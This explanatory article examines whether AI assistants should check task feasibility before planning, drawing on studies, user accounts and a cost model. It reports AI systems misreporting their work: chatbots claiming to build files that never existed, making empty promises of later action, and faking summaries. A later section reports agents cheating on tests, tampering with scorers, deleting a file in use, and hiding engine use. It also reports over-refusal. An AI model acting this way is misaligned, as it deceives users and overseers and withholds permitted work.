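# Should AI assistants check whether they can do a task before planning it with the user?

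## What does it mean to check feasibility before planning with a user?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and also carry out tasks, such as writing and running software, searching for flights and producing documents. For larger tasks, the assistant usually begins by asking what the user wants, and the two agree on a plan. A feasibility assessment is the assistant's judgement, before it starts the work, about whether it can complete the task with the tools, time and ability it has. Checking feasibility before planning means making that judgement before asking the user many questions about what the result should look like.

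Researchers have not yet tested this policy as a whole in real planning conversations. They have studied its parts: how agents react to missing tools, how well models forecast their own success, and what happens when developers train models to decline. The word "infeasible" has different meanings across these studies.

### Where a check can go

A planning conversation has five stages: request, elicitation, plan, execution and result. Elicitation means asking the user for the preferences and details the task requires.

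Suppose a woman asks an assistant to make an illustrated history of her family as a print-ready file and email it to her next Friday. The assistant asks which branches of the family to include, how far back to go, what tone she likes and what page size the printer takes. She answers and spends an evening scanning photographs, and they agree on twelve chapters. The assistant writes the text and lays out the pages, and she finds out on Friday whether the file arrives.

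The assistant could judge feasibility at any point in that sequence. Right after the request it knows almost nothing about the book, but it can already check whether it has an email tool. If it checks only after the scanning and the chapter plan, the result is late disclosure, meaning the user learns that the task is impossible after she has already spent effort on it.

Some designs put the check at the planning stage. In *CURA* (2026), a system of alarms for agents that operate a computer, the planner submits its plan with a field for why the task may be infeasible. It still drafts its best attempt, and the agent that executes the plan confirms the suspicion only if the attempt fails. The rationale in the planner's instructions is that an early flag is "better than discovering it 40 steps in". Those are steps the agent takes, though, and the user has not had to sit through a planning interview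 by then.

Human professionals check feasibility earlier than AI tools do. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) describes travel agents who questioned infeasible requests while still working out what the client wanted, and who immediately proposed alternatives. The AI tools in the study rarely did this. They accepted the stated wishes without question, and travellers often found the problems only after they had a plan.

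Some obstacles also come up too late for an early check to catch. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) built "trap" tasks in which the blocker appears only after the agent has begun work, and they time the decision from the moment decisive evidence first exists. For the family history, that moment might come when the user uploads her scans and half of them are too low-resolution to print. The assistant therefore has to be ready to revise the assessment it made when the user first asked.

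### Why the family history might be impossible

The email on Friday may run into a hard limit, which means the assistant cannot send it at all because it lacks a needed affordance. Affordances are what a deployed assistant can actually do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes among them the assistant's tools and whether it can act after its reply ends, schedule later actions, keep memory across sessions, and place obligations on other people. Without an email tool, the assistant cannot send the file, which the paper calls a capability failure. Without a scheduler, the assistant will not be running on Friday unless the user happens to write to it that day, which the paper calls a temporal failure. Fixing one failure does not fix the other, so an assistant with email but no scheduler could send the file today but still fail to send it on Friday.

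The deployment's configuration determines both failures before the assistant starts asking what the user wants, so they are the easiest to check for early. The assistant may still lack the information it needs for that check. Developers describe a model's tools to it, but Tang and colleagues point out that developers almost never tell it whether it will run again after the conversation. An assistant that agrees to act on Friday anyway makes an empty commitment, a promise of later action that neither its tools nor its runtime can carry out.

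The book itself raises a different problem, a reliability limit, where the assistant can attempt the task but often fails. Suppose it has tools for writing text, generating images and assembling a file, but long illustrated files often come out with missing pictures or captions on the wrong page. Checking feasibility then means estimating the chance of success, which the assistant can't do from a list of its tools alone.

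Whether such failures can be predicted depends partly on how they are spread across tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded about half the time on tasks of a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average of 50% can therefore include many tasks on which a model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, and a good forecaster could in principle identify them.

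Chen and colleagues define feasibility by the task and its environment, whereas success also depends on the agent. They would therefore call the family history feasible even if the assistant failed at it nine times in ten. This definition works well for building a benchmark, but the user wants to know whether she will get a book, so a feasibility assessment in the sense used here also has to cover reliability.

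Finally, the user's wishes may conflict with one another. If she wants a full page for each of 150 relatives and the printer accepts at most 100 pages, no assistant or professional designer can produce the book. *TREK* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, contains 267 provably impossible tasks of this kind, a third of its total. Some name a hotel that is not in the database, some need a flight between cities that no route connects, and some set a budget below the lowest achievable cost. Better tools would not help the user with 150 relatives. She has to give something up, and she can choose what only if the assistant tells her about the conflict. A questionnaire in *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, lists several possible responses. The agent can explain the conflict, with or without offering alternatives, or it can move to a workable variant without clearly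 saying that the original was impossible. In this case, the last response would produce a 100-page book that leaves out fifty relatives.

### "Cannot", "may not" and "not yet clear"

An assistant can decline a task for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on when language models decline to answer, separates three grounds: whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the query and response fit human values. If the user asks the assistant to print a living cousin's medical records in the book, it may refuse on grounds of privacy even though it could typeset them. Because that kind of refusal is about permission, better tools or more practice should not change it.

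Ambiguity is harder to classify. Wen and colleagues put ambiguous questions under answerability, and Chen and colleagues count an underspecified task as infeasible and say the correct response is to stop and point out the gap. Both choices make sense for a system that gets one message and must act on it. In a planning conversation, the purpose of elicitation is to remove ambiguity. If the assistant does not know which side of the family the book should cover, it should ask, since the missing detail does not show whether it can make the book.

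Data from real use suggest that the two situations are about equally common, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13% of the agent's stops, and missing credentials or access for 12%. A user can fix a vague request by explaining what she wants, but if credentials or access are missing, she has to provide them or take the job elsewhere.

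Questions also take up the user's time. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, directed the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, since trivial questions "may waste the user's time and cognitive bandwidth"; *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces the passage. Even a sensible question about chapter headings wastes the user's time if the assistant could never have produced the book.

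### How to grade a forecast

To check for reliability limits, the assistant needs at least a rough estimate of how likely it is to succeed. An estimate made before any attempt is called in-advance confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) contrasts it with after-the-fact confidence, which a model gives once it has an answer to inspect. Most earlier research on language models concerned after-the-fact confidence, which comes too late to spare the user an interview.

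A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its actual success rates, so that it completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

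Suppose a model forecasts an 80% chance of success on each of ten tasks and completes five. It is overconfident by 30 points, the difference between its average forecast and its success rate. (Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 80% would complete five or fewer only about 3% of the time.) It also shows no discrimination, because it gave the same forecast for the tasks it failed as for the tasks it completed. The table compares it with two other imaginary models that complete the same five tasks. The Brier score in the last column is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

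| Forecasts | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten tasks | 30 points | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 90% for the five successes, 70% for the five failures | 30 points | 1 | 0.25 |
| 50% for all ten tasks | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The model that always forecasts 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which tasks to accept. The one that forecasts either 90% or 70% is badly overconfident, but it gives the higher forecast to exactly the tasks it can do, and a developer who noticed this could correct the numbers afterwards. Both models have the same Brier score, which is a reason to measure calibration and discrimination separately.

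Abstention here means declining to answer a question or attempt a task because failure is too likely. Selective prediction means attempting only tasks where confidence is high enough, which lowers coverage (the share of tasks attempted) in exchange for higher accuracy on the tasks attempted. With a threshold of 80%, the model that forecasts 90% or 70% attempts five tasks and completes all five. The models with constant forecasts can only accept every task or decline every task, at any threshold. If the threshold is too high, the assistant declines tasks it could have done, which is called over-refusal.

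A single confidence score may not be enough to judge feasibility, even when it works as intended. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five fairly small open models on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The models' confidence in their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well (AUROC 0.64 to 0.84), but distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones much less well (0.54 to 0.67). On real Reddit questions, some of which rested on a false premise, the latter range fell to 0.50 to 0.58. Larger models may do better, and questions are simpler than tasks, but the results suggest that whether an assistant is likely to do a task well should be assessed separately from whether anyone can do it at all.

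### From rejecting inputs to declining tasks

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of a machine that abstains to papers that Chow and Hellman each published in 1970, on classifiers that could withhold a verdict and leave the case to a person. One design in the survey places a separate filter in front of the classifier, so that rejected inputs never reach it. This saves computation when the classifier needs a lot of it, but the filter misses many of the classifier's mistakes because it works without the classifier's output. An assistant that checks feasibility before planning makes much the same trade-off, because checking early takes less work but leaves it with less information.

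Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked this question about language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They distinguished P(True), the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct, from P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that it will answer a question correctly, judged without reference to any particular answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were correct as the target for P(IK), so 20 correct answers gave a target of two thirds. They then trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict that fraction from the question.

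A predictor that can tell which questions a model will answer correctly on one kind of task may not be able to do so on another. For the largest model, a predictor trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test in which a model completes a passage from a story. Training on a wider mix of tasks that included LAMBADA raised the LAMBADA score to 0.853.

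The forecasts changed with the information available to the model. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers supplied the relevant Wikipedia article. An assistant's feasibility assessment should likewise change when the assistant gains or loses a tool. It is less clear how far P(IK) reflected a model's knowledge of itself. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data, each model's forecasts averaged only five to seven percentage points higher on questions that it alone could answer than on questions that only the other could. Much of what the predictors had learned may have been how hard a question is for models in general.

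By 2024 researchers were asking about skills as well as knowledge. Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024), in *Defining Boundaries*, assembled 1,898 infeasible requests and 1,850 feasible ones. Their infeasible requests fall into four categories:

- physical interaction, such as changing a car tyre at the roadside
- virtual interaction, such as booking a flight
- non-text input or output, such as translating the speech in a video
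- self-awareness, such as recounting a time when the model surprised others by its actions

When asked for a confidence score before attempting a request, GPT-4 separated feasible from infeasible requests with an AUROC of 0.965. GPT-4o, given a different set of infeasible requests and no prompt to consider feasibility, declined only about 58% of them. These results come from different models and datasets, but they suggest that a model able to recognize infeasible requests may often fail to do so unless asked.

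Zhang and colleagues chose to study text-only models without tools, so their categories are now dated. Under their scheme, the family history would have been infeasible for two reasons, the pictures and the email. Many assistants can now produce images, so the question is how reliably they can make the illustrations. Whether the email is possible depends on the deployment. A fixed list of impossible tasks goes out of date as developers add tools, so an assistant has to judge feasibility by what it can currently do.

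A model can answer a trivia question in seconds and assess its answer afterwards, but models have recently begun attempting much longer tasks. The median turn in Claude Code is still short, at about 45 seconds, but Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and systems of several agents can work for hours. Barkan and colleagues point out that attempting a long task uses resources, so a forecast is most useful before the attempt begins. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed an essential tool from tasks and asked nine models to judge beforehand whether they could do them. Even the best model chose to go ahead 23.5% of the time.

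## What does it cost users to learn late that an assistant cannot do the task?

When an assistant goes ahead with a task it cannot do, the user bears the consequences, which are usually worse the later she finds out. Several users have described what this was like.

PC Gamer's *I have been fooled* describes a Reddit user who spent 16 days working with ChatGPT on an illustrated book for underprivileged children. The text was the user's own retelling of Indian myths, which had already taken two and a half months, and ChatGPT's job was to polish the writing and supply the pictures. ChatGPT said it was building a 700-page book. When the user asked on a Reddit forum how to download the 487 MB file, the replies explained that it did not exist.

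The magazine's reporter then asked ChatGPT for an illustrated edition of *Moby-Dick*. It listed what it needed from him, including the text, style instructions and an output format, and produced a sample page with placeholder text in place of the pictures. When he asked for the whole book, it asked more questions about his preferences. It also told him that its PDF tools were "temporarily unavailable" and that he could settle further details while he waited. The extra questions did harm here because each one implied that the book was coming.

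In TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, a journalist wanted a spreadsheet made from nine photographs of printed tables, with about 250 entries on Britain's first registered black belts in Brazilian jiu-jitsu. ChatGPT mentioned that Google Docs could extract the text, but strongly recommended that he leave the transcription to ChatGPT, and promised a download link in its next message. An hour later nothing had arrived, and ChatGPT estimated another two to three hours. It said it would assume six columns unless he objected. The next day it told him that it could not work on anything once a reply had ended.

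*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an American business owner, given the pseudonym Rhonda, who asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. The chatbot promised it would and told her several times that it was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself.

All three accounts come from the users themselves, and news outlets rarely report on chatbots that decline promptly. The cases show what kinds of loss late disclosure can cause, but not how often it happens.

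### Time, deadlines and other options

Learning late that an assistant cannot do a task causes only part of the loss from the failure. If ChatGPT had told the Reddit user on the first day that it could not assemble a 700-page file, the user would still have needed another way to make the book, but would have had 16 more days to find one. The user still had the stories, which had taken far longer.

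Users also lose less when they only wait for the assistant than when they do work of their own. The journalist watched television while he believed the transcription was running, so he lost a day but little effort. A user who spends an evening scanning family photographs for a book that never arrives loses the effort as well.

How much the lost time matters depends on the deadline. None of the three users reported missing one, but Rhonda came close. She had ten hours left, which was enough to make the slides herself but probably not enough to hire a designer. Learning on the day she asked that the assistant couldn't do the task would have done her much less harm.

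A false promise also gives the user a reason to stop looking for other options. The journalist passed over Google Docs because ChatGPT recommended its own service. He doesn't report whether Google Docs could have read the tables, so he may not have lost much by this. He eventually got his data by having ChatGPT transcribe one page at a time, and the Reddit user settled on the same method for the book. As far as the two articles show, both could have started that way on the first day. An early check would have led them to this smaller task.

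### How common such failures are

Nobody seems to have counted how often users learn late that a task is impossible. Incident databases offer little help because they seldom record the exchange between the user and the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note this limit in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which classifies 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at users' complaints instead. The team, from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated between January 2025 and June 2026. They were looking for delegation failures, which they define as cases where an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from the user's expectations. A language model found 6,623 of them in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. (The researchers set it to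 avoid false alarms, and in a check against human readers it missed about a third of the failures.)

The largest category, with 15.4% of the failures, was idle execution, in which an agent keeps running and using resources without making progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Some of these agents may have been stuck on tasks they could not do, and others on tasks they could have finished with clearer instructions. In both cases the user learns late that no result is coming, so the category overlaps with late disclosure but is not a measure of it.

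Agents that misstated their own tools accounted for 3.1% of failures. Mittal and colleagues give the example of an agent that had a Gmail connection but told a user it could not send email, which is over-refusal. The 3.1% is therefore not the share of failures in which agents claimed tools they lacked.

The researchers also excluded pure capability failures, such as an agent failing to solve a coding problem. If an agent planned a project with a user for an hour and then honestly reported that it could not do the work, the user's complaint would probably not appear in the data, even though this would be a clear case of late disclosure.

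The Reddit counts don't measure prevalence either, as Mittal and colleagues say. People post about what annoys or surprises them. The team also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, who read short scenarios and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The ranking of failures by number of Reddit reports had almost no relation to the ranking by users' experience (rank correlation 0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Of the 17 people who rated idle execution, 11 had experienced it. That suggests it is common among heavy users, but 17 people give only a rough estimate, and most of the survey sample were software engineers or researchers.

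The participants also rated how severe each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate failures as more severe when they thought them harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. One explanation is that a hidden failure has longer to do damage. We can't tell from the ratings whether this is right, because about half of them came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating.

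False statements about tools ranked near the bottom for severity, at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is some evidence against treating every such statement as a serious harm, although severity ratings may be a poor guide to a failure's consequences for users. One participant threw away an agent's changes and redid the work, yet called the failure only slightly serious. People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less severe than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users have learned ways to deal with the problem.

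### Whether users lose trust

Beacock and colleagues found little sign that users abandon an assistant that has let them down badly. They studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Among participants who felt that AI had made them more capable, even consequential errors did little to change how they used it.

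Rhonda kept using her chatbot after the failed presentation. She weighed that failure against much larger benefits, including help recognising the signs of spiritual abuse and leaving a religious cult. Another participant, a medical student, asked for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that the chatbot had invented a key figure. He told the researchers that this couldn't break his trust because he had never trusted the chatbot.

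The study recruited only daily users, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad experience. Its finding also applies only to the participants who felt they had gained from AI. Several of its authors work for Google, which sells a chatbot. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, participants who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again than those who had only imagined one, but that survey has the same gap because it recruited people who were still delegating.

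The failure may have caused users serious trouble even if they keep using the assistant. Rhonda made her own slides in the last hours before an important meeting, and a company that looked only at whether she came back would miss this.

Users may also keep using an assistant but trust it less on particular points. The Reddit user kept using ChatGPT but resolved not to believe in a file until it was delivered. Participants in Mittal and colleagues' survey often responded to misrepresentation by checking the agent's output by hand. These habits are sensible, but they take time on later tasks, including those the assistant does well.

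### Whether earlier news would help

The cases suggest that the three users would have been better off knowing sooner, but can't isolate the effect of timing. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign users to learn about the same limit before or after a planning conversation, then compare the time they spent, their results and their later behaviour. No published experiment appears to have done this, though some have tested how an assistant should word its limits.

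The closest evidence comes from customer service. *Chatbots are cost-effective but can create customer fury* (2022), a summary from Queensland University of Technology, describes a study by Yu-Shan Huang and Paula Dootson in the *Journal of Retailing and Consumer Services* on how customers react when a service chatbot fails. Customers who learned only after the failure that a human employee was available were more likely than those who learned it early in the conversation to deal with their feelings instead of the problem, which can lead to aggression. Dootson recommends that companies mention the human option early.

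The opposite was true of customers who felt they were participating heavily in the service, who were more likely to react aggressively if the offer of a human came early. This matters for planning conversations because a user who has answered a dozen questions about her family history has participated a good deal.

Neither result transfers directly to AI assistants. Huang and Dootson varied when customers heard about a source of help, whereas an assistant that checks feasibility gives the user bad news about itself. They also measured anger rather than wasted days or lost alternatives. Dootson's explanation for the reversal is that an early offer of human help may suggest that the company has staff available but does not value the customer enough to start with one. An assistant with no human colleague would not give that impression. The study is still a reason to test early disclosure separately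 on highly involved users, who might react differently from everyone else.

### Why users may not notice

Users can find out sooner only if they see a sign that the assistant is failing. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without tools, so it could not open web pages, run code, receive files or return images. A language model screened 11,429 conversations involving Python code, and the researchers then read the likely candidates and identified 450 in which a user's request assumed an ability the assistant lacked.

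About half of these, 221, involved internet access. In others, users treated the assistant as a calculator (85), asked it to run code (84), or wanted a picture or other non-text output (62). Some users may just have been testing what it could do.

In one exchange, a user asked an assistant to compare two data files and supplied links to them. The assistant asked for the files as attachments. It said that it could not receive uploads only after the user asked how to attach them.

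O'Brien and colleagues searched the 450 conversations for explicit refusals, such as "I cannot", and found them in only 31%, though their search would have missed indirect acknowledgements. The rate was 63% for pictures and other non-text output but 25% for internet access, probably because a text-only assistant can't easily fake a picture but can easily write a plausible summary of a page it has never opened. In one conversation, a user asked for a reminder to make a phone call in two days, and the assistant confirmed that it had set one for 2 p.m. Tang and colleagues later measured how often newer models make such empty commitments.

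Faked success can also lead the user to investigate the wrong problem. One user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset and gave a link to the data. The assistant could not open the link, so it guessed the column names. When the program crashed, it told the user to check that the data had loaded correctly and contained those columns.

Users seem to learn more from failures they can see. O'Brien and colleagues used internet addresses to roughly identify individuals. Of the 144 addresses with requests that assumed internet access, 26 made them in more than one conversation, compared with none of the 62 addresses with requests for non-text output. People who saw the assistant fail to draw a picture may have adjusted their expectations, or they may have left for another service and so disappeared from the records. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

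Many current assistants can search the web and run code, but two assistants with similar chat windows can have different tools. O'Brien and colleagues recommend showing users, outside the conversation, which abilities the assistant has and which commonly expected ones are missing.

### Failures that nobody discloses

The Reddit user, the journalist and Rhonda all eventually discovered that the work did not exist. If an agent delivers something that only looks finished, the user may rely on it without ever learning that the task failed. Reports of actions the agent had not taken made up 10.3% of the failures in Mittal and colleagues' Reddit data, more than three times the share for misstated tools. In one case, an agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had left one unchanged.

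Tests of cheating give some idea of how often current agents take such shortcuts. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates at the other end of the ranking, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise, but the gap is so large that a user's risk depends heavily on which model she uses.

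Cheating in these tests includes faking results, tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent was supposed to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

That agent did free up space, so its failure was in how it behaved. The most useful scenarios for studying late disclosure would be ones that an agent cannot complete honestly, where the right response is to say so. Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary and keeps the test items private, so we don't know whether any of the 25 are of this kind. A low cheating rate could therefore mean either that a model usually succeeds honestly or that it usually admits failure.

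*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found that models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The paper interprets this to mean that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still solve the task honestly. If that is right, the risk of a faked result is highest on the tasks that a feasibility check ought to catch.

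Some undisclosed shortcuts may come from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to show its own ability at chess against a top chess program. Astra used a chess engine to choose its moves in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, Astra played all five further games without the engine and lost. The sample is small, but a user who doesn't say what counts as doing the task may get a result that hides the model's real limits.

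Users can't reliably find out by asking the model afterwards. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

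## When is an early check worth its cost?

An early check helps users whose tasks are impossible, but it can also turn away users whose tasks the assistant could have done. A small model shows what the balance depends on. It uses six quantities:

- q, the share of requests that are infeasible
- s, the share of infeasible requests that the check catches
- f, the share of feasible requests that the check wrongly stops
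- c, the user effort that an early catch saves
- L, the user's loss from a wrong stop
- k, the cost of running the check

The average gain per request is then:

net gain = q·s·c − (1 − q)·f·L − k

The first term is the effort saved on impossible tasks, and the second is the loss on tasks that the assistant should have accepted.

This example uses invented numbers to estimate how much user time an early check saves. Out of 1,000 requests, 200 are infeasible. The check catches 70% of these, and each catch saves 20 minutes of questions and preparation, or 2,800 minutes in all. The check also wrongly stops 5% of the 800 feasible requests. Those 40 users each lose an hour finding another tool or doing the work themselves, which comes to 2,400 minutes. Each check takes six seconds, or 100 minutes in total. The net saving is 300 minutes, or 0.3 minutes per request.

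If the check wrongly stops 10% of feasible requests, it loses 2.1 minutes per request. It breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 5.6%, so a developer would need to know the rate to within a percentage point to tell whether this check helps. The table shows how the result changes with the other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Net gain per request (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | +0.3 |
| 10% false alarms | −2.1 |
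| 5% false alarms, but only 10% of requests are infeasible | −1.4 |
| 5% false alarms, but a catch saves only 10 minutes | −1.1 |
| 10% false alarms, but a false alarm costs only 2 minutes | +2.54 |

The fourth row could describe the same check run halfway through the planning conversation. Only effort the user has not yet spent counts towards c, so finding a problem is worth less the later it happens.

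The formula also gives different results for hard limits and reliability limits. Checking a list for an email tool should produce few false alarms, and with none, the check in the example would gain 2.7 minutes per request. Predicting whether a long illustrated file will come out right is much more error-prone, so false alarms could easily cancel the benefit.

### What coding agents show

A similar trade-off has been measured in coding agents, though there the checks run during the work and save computing costs instead of user effort. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read the last three steps of an agent's run and stop it if it seemed likely to fail. Stopping runs lowers the cost per solved task only if the share of computing cost it saves exceeds the share spent on monitoring plus the share of otherwise successful runs that it stops.

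On 425 real software problems, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna without a monitor cost $28.44. Monitoring those runs for failure with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, cost $33.20, more than the runs themselves. A small monitor cost $0.44. It caught only 5% of the failing runs but let 99% of the successful ones continue, and it lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%.

When Claude Opus 5 monitored another Claude model's runs on the same problems, it predicted failure better than any other monitor in the study but still cost more than it saved. It avoided 16% of the computing cost, but the monitoring added 45%, so each solved task cost about a third more.

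On a second, more expensive set of problems, the small monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24%, even though it stopped more runs that would have succeeded (about 40) than runs that would have failed (about 30). This counts as a saving because lost successes are valued at the cost of computing replacements. A user with a single task would value a lost success much more, so these savings don't show whether similar checks would help her.

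### Warning instead of declining

In the last row of the table, the assistant warns the user and lets her decide. A false alarm then takes her perhaps two minutes to read and think about, so a check with 10% false alarms goes from losing 2.1 minutes per request to saving 2.54.

This result depends on users heeding correct warnings and continuing despite mistaken ones, and they may be unable to tell which is which. Of every 1,000 users in the example, the assistant warns 140 whose tasks are impossible and 80 whose tasks are feasible. If all 220 give up, warning has the same effect as declining, and the loss is again 2.1 minutes per request. If all 220 ignore the warning, nobody saves any effort and the loss is about 0.26 minutes per request. There is a loss whenever the same fraction of each group gives up. A warning therefore needs to contain something users can check, such as "I have no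 email tool here", which they can check in their settings, rather than just "this may be difficult".

False alarms also do less harm when the work done so far is kept. In one experiment in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor stopped coding runs that looked likely to fail, and the same model then tried again. The researchers set the monitor to tolerate stopping about 25% of runs that would have succeeded. The share of problems solved still rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when the new attempt could inspect and reuse the stopped run's code edits, but only to 66.8% when it had to start from nothing. An assistant that declines a task could similarly give the user a summary of their answers to take to another tool.

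### How likely must success be?

So far the check has given a yes or no. If it instead gives a level of confidence that the assistant can do the task, the assistant needs a threshold below which to decline.

Let p be the chance that the assistant can do the task. If it goes ahead, the user loses c minutes when the task proves impossible, so her average loss is (1 − p)·c. If it declines, she loses L minutes when the task was feasible, so her average loss is p·L. Declining is better when p is below c/(c + L). If c is 20 and L is 60, this threshold is 20/80, or 25%. If the assistant warns her instead, and an unnecessary warning takes only two minutes, the threshold rises to 20/22, or about 91%. The assistant should therefore warn users about many tasks that it should not decline.

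This is a version of Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's classifier incurs one penalty for a wrong label and another for withholding a label. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), it should withhold the label when the expected penalty for its best guess exceeds the penalty for withholding. The assistant's case differs slightly because declining harms the user only if the task was feasible.

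The assistant doesn't need a very precise forecast to apply the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a two-way choice in which the penalty for withholding a label is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The classifier should commit to a label if it is more than 80% likely to be correct, so the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. Systematic errors matter more. An assistant that never puts its chance of success below 70%, even for tasks it always fails, would not decline any task if the threshold were 25%.

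Even if a developer corrects for this, one threshold may not suit every kind of task. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. An assistant that estimates its chances of success accurately for spreadsheets but overestimates them for illustrated books could likewise use a different threshold for each.

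Models may not apply such a rule even when told the penalty for an error. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a stated penalty for an error. With a penalty of 4 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 80% confident, and with 100 points, only if it is about 99% confident. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose.

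The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. But because the models were overconfident, all ten still averaged below zero, the score they would have gotten by never answering.

### Trading coverage for fewer failures

With a stricter threshold, the assistant attempts fewer tasks, which lowers coverage, but risk, the share of attempted tasks that fail, usually falls too. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the modern theory of this tradeoff to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who asked in 2010 how much coverage a system must give up to reach a target accuracy. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the idea to deep neural networks and gave a method that keeps risk below a chosen level with high probability.

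A model's accuracy on the questions it answers and its coverage, the share of questions it answers, can each be misleading alone. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the second, but it also answers only 4.95% correctly, against 72%. The second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so these figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain. The paper therefore compares risk, the share of answers that are wrong, at the same coverage.

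In the earlier example, an assistant without a check accepts all 1,000 requests and fails on 200, a risk of 20%. With a check that has 5% false alarms, it accepts 820 requests and fails on 60, a risk of 7.3%. With 10% false alarms, it accepts 780 and again fails on 60, a risk of 7.7%. The two checks have nearly the same risk, but the one with 5% false alarms saves users time on average, while the one with 10% wastes it.

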